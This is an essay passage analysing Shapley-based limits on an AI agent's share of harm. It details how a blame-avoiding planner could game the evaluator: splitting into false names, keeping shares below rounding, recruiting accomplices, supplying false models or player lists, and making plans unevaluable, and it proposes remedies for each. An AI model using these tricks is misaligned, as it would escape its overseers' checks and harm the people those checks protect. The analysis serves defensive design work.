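$$\alpha \times \text{estimate} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{prior mean}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

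where τ is the standard deviation of the true shares and s is the standard error of the estimate. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the mean.

Suppose the true shares average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as the standard error. Then α is 1/2, and the correction raises an estimate of 0.15 to 0.175. The lowest of 100 estimates averages about 0.129, which the correction raises to 0.165. This is also the average true share of the plan the agent would choose.

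Choosing among the adjusted shares doesn't cause the same problem if the prior is correct, although readers of the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, since the adjusted shares are estimates too. With a correct prior, each adjusted share is the average true share of plans with the same original estimate, and choosing a plan because of its estimate doesn't change this average.

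Adjustment can also change which plan looks best. With the same prior, a plan with an estimate of 0.14 from 400 orders has an adjusted share of about 0.166. A plan with an estimate of 0.145 from 10,000 orders has an adjusted share of about 0.147, because its estimate is much more reliable. Only the second plan's adjusted share is below the limit of 0.15. But 0.147 is an average, so the agent still needs a margin to be confident of complying.

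Ben-Haim says the difficulty is where to get the prior. Suppose the designer wrongly believes that the plans' shares average 0.10, again with a standard deviation of 0.02. The adjustment then lowers an estimate of 0.20 to 0.15, so the plan passes. If all the true shares are 0.20, about half the plans would pass, compared with 0.6% without the adjustment. An optimistic prior can therefore do far more damage than the curse it was meant to correct.

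Empirical Bayes methods reduce this risk by estimating the prior from the plans themselves. If 100 plans all have a true share of 0.20, their estimates vary about as much as chance alone would produce, so the method moves nearly all of them close to 0.20. But it can also make an unusually safe plan look too risky. If 99 plans have a true share of 0.20 and one has 0.10, the method would typically raise an estimate of 0.10 to about 0.17, and the agent would reject the only plan that complies.

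In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) try to make the method less sensitive to a bad prior by adjusting the shrinkage for each experiment. They report less bias and more reliable intervals than existing methods in simulations and in experiments at Meta, even when some of their assumptions were badly wrong. A company that runs many experiments can compare its past predictions with later results, but an agent's designer can't do this for shares because nobody observes the true share of a harm. Very large samples for a few plans could provide a substitute.

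### Uncertainty about the other agents

Estimates can also be wrong because the other agents' policies are uncertain. Triantafyllou and colleagues study this problem in blame attribution after the event. They assume that an investigator knows only a range of plausible policies for each agent, perhaps from past behaviour, and they compare three ways to calculate Shapley blame:

- A point estimate uses a single best guess of everyone's policy.
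- The "valid" method uses the plausible policies under which the group performs best, so that the total blame never exceeds the true total.
- The "Blackstone-consistent" method finds each agent's lowest blame under any plausible policies.

The last is named after the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the methods in their gridworld and graph environments by adding random errors to the agents' true policies. Point estimates typically assigned too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The valid method kept the total blame down but could still over-blame an individual. The Blackstone-consistent method never over-blamed anyone, but it assigned less blame as the uncertainty grew. With four agents, it also took about 92 seconds per calculation, compared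 with 2 seconds for a point estimate.

A planner can't rely on point estimates to err towards too much blame. The total blame is the gap between the best possible performance and the estimated performance, so point estimates assign too much when errors make the agents look worse than they are. If the agents behave very badly, errors could easily make them look better, and the estimates would then assign too little. The experiments also calculated blame for one set of policies at a time, without choosing the lowest result from many plans.

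The snowy junction shows why the Blackstone-consistent method is unsuitable for enforcing a limit on an agent's share. The first car plans not to brake and knows only that the second car will brake with a probability r between 0 and 0.5. Under Mu and Najib's baseline, the first car's share is 0.64 − 0.16r, which is between 0.56 and 0.64. The Blackstone-consistent method gives the lowest of these values, 0.56, so a limit of 0.6 allows the first car to go ahead. If the second car never brakes, the first car's true share is 0.64, which is over the limit.

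Giving a driver the benefit of the doubt before a crash puts the people he might hit at greater risk, while doing so afterwards only leaves some of the harm unassigned. But Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that even under-blaming after the event can encourage bad behaviour, because it reduces the penalties.

A cautious planner would instead use the highest plausible share, which is 0.64 here. Finding it exactly may be hard, since the same policies must apply to every coalition. Triantafyllou and colleagues simplify the calculation of the lowest share by choosing the policies separately for each coalition, which can only lower the result. Doing the same for the highest share can only raise it, and at the junction gives 0.66. Both figures are over the limit, so the first car would have to brake or find out more about the other driver. If it learned that the second car brakes between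 40% and 50% of the time, its highest plausible share would fall to 0.58 and the plan would comply.

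## Which errors an agent can exploit on purpose

An agent that picks the best-looking of many plans benefits from errors without looking for them. An agent that wants a low share for its own sake could also look for ways to lower its computed share while doing just as much harm. Some of these ways don't depend on errors, because even an exact share can fall when a lorry chooses the more dangerous route or when one agent acts under several names.

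### One agent under several names

Three firms each release 2 units of a chemical into a lake, and the fish die if the total reaches 5. All three firms are needed, so each has a share of 1/3. If one firm splits into two subsidiaries that release 1 unit each, the lake still receives 6 units, but there are now four agents and 24 joining orders. A subsidiary is pivotal only if those ahead of it have released exactly 4 units, so both other firms must have joined and the other subsidiary must not have. This happens in two orders, so each subsidiary has a share of 2/24 = 1/12.

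The subsidiaries together have a share of 1/6, half of what the firm had before. The four shares must still add up to 1, so the other two firms' shares each rise from 1/3 to 5/12, although neither firm has changed anything.

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives the voting version of this example. It studies players who split their votes among false identities to gain power. Sometimes the split lowers their combined power instead, which is the result an agent avoiding blame would want. The same split can also raise their combined power or leave it unchanged, depending on the threshold.

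| Threshold | Firm's share before the split | Each subsidiary's share | Total after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A calculation by Rey and Rothe (2014), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, explains the difference. Suppose an agent that releases 2 units splits into two names with 1 unit each, and there are n other agents and a threshold of T. Let X be the number of coalitions of the others that total T − 1, and Y the number that total T − 2. If all these coalitions have k members, the split lowers the agent's total share by

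$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+2)!}\,(n-2k)(Y-X)$$

With a threshold of T = 5, the other two firms together total T − 1, so n = 2, k = 2, X = 1 and Y = 0, and the share falls by 1/6. With T = 6, they total T − 2, so X = 0 and Y = 1, and the share rises by 1/6. With T = 4, each relevant coalition contains one of the two other firms, so n − 2k = 0 and the share does not change.

Aziz and colleagues prove limits on how much an agent can change its share of a threshold harm by splitting into two names. With n agents before the split, the two names' combined share is at most 2n/(n + 1) times the agent's original share and at least 2/(n + 1) times it. The theorem on losses inverts the second factor, but the proof gives it correctly. With three agents, the factors are 3/2 and 1/2, so the thresholds of 6 and 5 are the extreme cases. With 100 agents that release 2 units each and a threshold of 199, splitting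 can reduce an agent's share from 1/100 to 1/5,050.

Using more names can reduce the share much further. Suppose two factories release 99 tonnes each and the fish die at 100 tonnes, so each factory's share is 1/2. If one of them assigns every tonne to a separate subsidiary, the other factory is pivotal unless it joins first, which happens in one order out of 100. Its share rises to 99/100, and the 99 subsidiaries have 1/100 between them. Even a split into only two subsidiaries would reduce their total to 1/3, because they can't reach 100 tonnes without the other factory. (Aziz and colleagues give 2/3 for a split of this kind, but they overlook that the two new agents fall short of the threshold together.)

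### Counting the names as one agent

If the limit applies to each name separately, an agent can't make its position worse by splitting, because no new name has a larger share than the agent had. This follows from Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover's proof that an agent in weighted voting never loses Shapley power by taking over another. With a threshold of 6 and a limit of 0.3, all three firms would have to refuse to release anything. After one firm splits, all four shares are 1/4 and the release can go ahead.

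A designer can respond by adding up the shares of everything that one principal (the person or organisation in charge) controls. This works for the threshold of 6, where the total is 1/2, but not for the threshold of 5, where the total is only 1/6. Merging the names into one player *before* computing the share fixes the problem completely, because it restores the original 1/3.

The main difficulty is finding out who controls which agents. Aziz and colleagues consider false names virtually impossible to detect in open anonymous environments such as the internet. Whether agents are merged into one player must also depend on who actually controls them, because an agent that could choose would merge whenever this helped it. If a harm needs all ten of the agents involved, five of them have half the responsibility between them, but as one player they would have only 1/6. An evaluator that can't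 tell whether two agents are independent could calculate the share both ways and use the larger figure, but it would then reject some plans that are actually within the limit.

An agent can also copy a resource under a second name. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that this copying never lowers the copier's total Shapley payoff if agents add less to larger coalitions. Suppose either of two arsonists could burn down a forest alone. If one adds a copy of himself, his total share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but each of his two names has only 1/3. Copying therefore makes sense for someone selling data, but it helps an agent stay under a blame limit only if the limit applies to each name separately.

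*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) proposes changing the coalition value as another remedy. In one test, two parties pooled images of handwritten digits to train a classifier, and one of them registered extra copies of its data. When the coalition value was the classifier's accuracy, the copier's combined share rose with each copy and the honest party's fell. Under the redesigned value, the two parties' shares stayed equal. A similar redesign for harm would have a serious drawback because the shares would no longer add up to the harm.

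Rey and Rothe prove that splitting into two names never changes an agent's total Banzhaf index, as long as the names can do together exactly what the agent could do alone. Splitting into three can lower it. If a harm needs three agents, each has an index of 1/4. If one of them splits into three names, the harm needs five agents with an index of 1/16 each, and the splitter's total falls to 3/16. With ten names, it would fall to about 0.005. The agent's Shapley total would rise in both cases.

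### Does computational difficulty protect the limit?

Finding a profitable split can be very hard. Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether any split would raise an agent's total share is NP-hard. An agent avoiding blame wants to lower its share instead. Rey and Rothe prove that deciding whether merging certain agents would raise their total share is PP-complete, even for two agents with equal weights. This is the same as deciding whether splitting the merged agent back into those parts would lower its total share. PP includes NP and contains problems such as deciding whether at least half of all candidate solutions work. A fast algorithm for PP problems could be used to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy quickly.

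Rey and Rothe suggest that such a hardness result can protect against manipulation, and that PP-hardness may protect better than NP-hardness. They also note that this protection is limited, because the difficulty comes from computing the shares exactly and good approximation methods exist.

Aziz and colleagues give a simple search that estimates shares by sampling random joining orders. It tries every way of splitting an agent's whole-number weight in two, estimates the two parts' combined share, and reports a split if the estimated gain is large enough. With high probability, it succeeds whenever some split would change the share in the desired direction by more than six times the sampling error. Their proof that the search rarely reports a split that doesn't help accounts for the chance of error in only one split. When there are many splits, some will look profitable by luck, but a manipulator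 can check its choice with fresh joining orders. If all the weights are small whole numbers, the search can use dynamic programming to compute the shares exactly.

Aziz and colleagues tested the search on random voting games with 5 to 24 players, whose average weight was 200, and with thresholds that ranged from zero to the total weight. The search found a split that raised the player's share in more than 95.5% of games. But fewer than 40% of all splits raised it, and in most settings more than 70% lowered it. An agent avoiding blame would therefore often succeed by choosing a split at random. Exceptions included games in which over 99% of splits raised the share. They also required a minimum size for an increase but mention none for a decrease, so some of the decreases may be negligible.

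Random voting games may not resemble real harms. But a theorem about the worst case gives very little protection in any setting, because a planner needs only one plan for which it can find a split, and it can choose its plans with that in mind. In the example of the two factories releasing 99 tonnes each, it doesn't need to search for a split.

The difficulty of computing shares also affects both the evaluator and the planner. If the evaluator can estimate shares well enough to enforce a limit, a planner with the same software can estimate them well enough to test a split. Aziz and colleagues reply that whoever computes the shares may have more computing power than the players. This does not hold for an agent that is supposed to compute its own share, because it needs the evaluator's tools to obey the limit.

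The results on splitting are theorems about threshold harms and experiments on random ones. For the errors below, worked examples can show that a loophole exists, but whether an AI planner would find and use it is conjecture. A planner might not need to understand the Shapley formula to do so. If its training rewarded low estimates, trial and error could lead it to plans whose share of the harm the evaluator underestimates. Neither paper on false names tests this. Aziz and colleagues conjecture only that false-name manipulation is widespread in the real world and may become a serious problem in systems with many agents.

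### Shares below the resolution

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each of which gives it a share of 0.009 in a separate harm. The shares add up to 0.9, but a limit of 0.1 per harm permits every action, even if the agent computes the shares exactly. The designer could instead set a budget of 0.1 for all the agent's actions together. With exact shares, the agent would have to stop after 11 actions. But if the evaluator is accurate only to within 0.01 and records anything smaller as zero, these actions use none of the budget.

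The simplest remedy is to stop rounding, which takes no extra computation. An estimate from 18,445 joining orders is usually much closer to the truth than its guarantee of 0.01. If the harm is all-or-nothing, a share of 0.009 means the agent is pivotal in about 166 of the sampled orders, and the standard error is only 0.0007. Adding up 100 independent estimates gives a total of about 0.9 with a standard error of 0.007. But errors in the same direction don't cancel. If a poor model made every estimate 0.005 too low, half a unit of harm would be left out of the budget over the 100 actions.

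A cautious designer could count each action at an upper bound on its share of the harm. Adding the guaranteed error of 0.01 to each estimated share would allow only five actions. A bound based on the binomial distribution would count each action at about 0.010 and allow nine. Exact shares would allow 11.

A budget also restricts harmless work. A delivery robot with a share of 0.0001 per trip would have to stop after 1,000 trips, however useful they were. An agent can also get around a budget that renews every month by spreading its actions over several months, and if each copy of the agent has its own budget, ten copies can do ten times as much. Someone therefore has to keep a single account for everything the principal controls and give larger harms more weight.

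Adding up shares is correct only for separate harms. An agent could release its 2 units in two instalments, and an evaluator that treated each instalment as a separate player would record 1/12 twice, as it did for the two subsidiaries. The evaluator needs to treat all steps that contribute to one harm as a single plan, so it must store earlier actions and recalculate their shares whenever a step is added.

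### Making the harm redundant

Some evaluators use the leave-one-out contribution instead of the Shapley share because it takes less computation, as *Who Deserves the Reward?* does when it assigns credit in training. If this shortcut were used to limit harm, it would reward an agent for making sure that the harm would happen even without that agent.

Suppose an agent's plan would cause a harm with probability 0.9, and nobody else is involved. Its leave-one-out contribution and its Shapley share are both 0.9. If it recruits an accomplice who independently has the same chance of causing the harm, the probability rises to 0.99. Without the agent it would still be 0.9, so the agent's leave-one-out contribution falls to 0.09, just below a limit of 0.1. Its Shapley share is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.495, still above the limit.

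The agent's Shapley share also falls when others join in, but much more slowly. The agent would need nine accomplices of this kind to get its share below 0.1. If it pays or instructs them, the evaluator could reasonably treat them and the agent as one player, and then recruiting them would only raise its share.

An agent can prevent this by sampling joining orders instead of testing only its own removal. Getting the error down to 0.01 requires about 37,000 coalition values, compared with two for the leave-one-out test. But a rough estimate is enough to catch the agent with one accomplice. If the coalition values are exact, 185 orders give an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, and an error of that size can't bring a share of 0.495 below the limit.

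### Supplying the inputs

Sound sampling can still give the wrong answer if the agent chooses the inputs. Suppose two factories each plan to release enough chemical to kill the fish. Each factory's share is 1/2 if a factory outside the coalition releases nothing. The first factory can get a lower figure by changing one input.

| What the first factory tells the evaluator | Input it changes | Its estimated share |
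|---|---|---|
| The truth | None | 1/2 |
| Its own chemical breaks down before it reaches the fish | Causal model | 0 |
| A factory that holds back will be replaced by an equally dirty one | Baseline | 0 |
| The other factory's release is part of the background, not a player's choice | Player list | 0 |
| Eight more factories will each release enough to kill the fish | Player list | 1/10 |

Using more joining orders would make these wrong answers more precise but would not correct them. In the third and fourth rows, the fish die whatever the coalition, so the attributable harm is zero, and the quick test that compares only the full and empty coalitions would also pass the plan. In the second and last rows, the attributable harm is still 1, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

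Players who contribute nothing don't affect anyone else's share, so the invented factories lower the agent's share only because in the model they can kill the fish.

In *Structural Control in Weighted Voting Games*, Rey and Rothe study adding or removing real players in order to change a given player's power. They proved that the problems about adding players are PP-hard, and Rothe later helped prove an even higher level of hardness for the Banzhaf index. Kaczmarek lists changing the threshold as another way to tamper with a player's power. These hardness results offer little protection against an agent that just reports false inputs, because everything in the table is easy to think of.

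An agent could also misreport what it knows about others. Triantafyllou and colleagues' methods for handling uncertainty assume that each agent's true policy lies within the range given to the evaluator. If the planner supplies a range that leaves out the true policy, using the highest share that the range allows no longer protects the evaluator. Outside the study of harm, researchers have shown that people can deliberately bias Shapley-based explanations of machine-learning models.

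The natural remedy is to have a separate evaluator, rather than the planner, choose the model, baseline and player list. Someone then has to build and maintain a second model of the world, which may be expensive. The evaluator will also know less than the planner about some things, such as how the planner's machinery works, so it has to allow for more possibilities and will reject more plans. It could accept information from the planner and check it, but checking takes time. If both systems learned from the same data, they may share blind spots, which separating them will not fix.

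The evaluator should also limit resubmissions, so that the planner can't keep trying until it gets a lucky estimate. Revealing only whether the plan passed would make it harder to learn the evaluator's weaknesses, but an honest planner would have less guidance on how to improve its plan.

### Plans that nobody can evaluate

If a system approves any plan it can't evaluate by a deadline, an agent has a reason to make harmful plans hard to evaluate. Adding participants makes the exact share harder to compute, but the evaluator can still estimate it by sampling. At one second per coalition value, an evaluator with ten minutes can sample 300 joining orders. If the values are exact, this gives an error of at most 0.08 with 95% confidence, whether there are ten agents or ten thousand.

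Making each simulation slower is much more effective. If one coalition value takes an hour to compute, the evaluator has no result after ten minutes. A planner could do this by including a component that takes very long to simulate, or by leaving important decisions to a program it hasn't written yet.

Refusing any plan that the evaluator can't assess in time is the safest response, but some useful plans are complicated for good reasons, such as a hospital's response to an epidemic, and refusing them also does harm. A rival could also exploit the rule by making its own behaviour so hard to simulate that the agent can't get any plan approved.

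A less drastic rule assumes the worst only about the part of the plan that the evaluator can't assess. If one of a plan's ten steps is opaque, the evaluator can replace it with the most harmful action it might be and calculate the agent's share as usual. This gives an upper bound if the others' plans don't depend on the agent's, because the agent's plan then affects only the coalitions that include the agent. How far the bound exceeds the true share depends on how much the opaque step could do. The bound may be close if the step is a choice between two delivery routes, but it will probably be too high for the plan to pass if the step is a program with access to the whole chemical plant.
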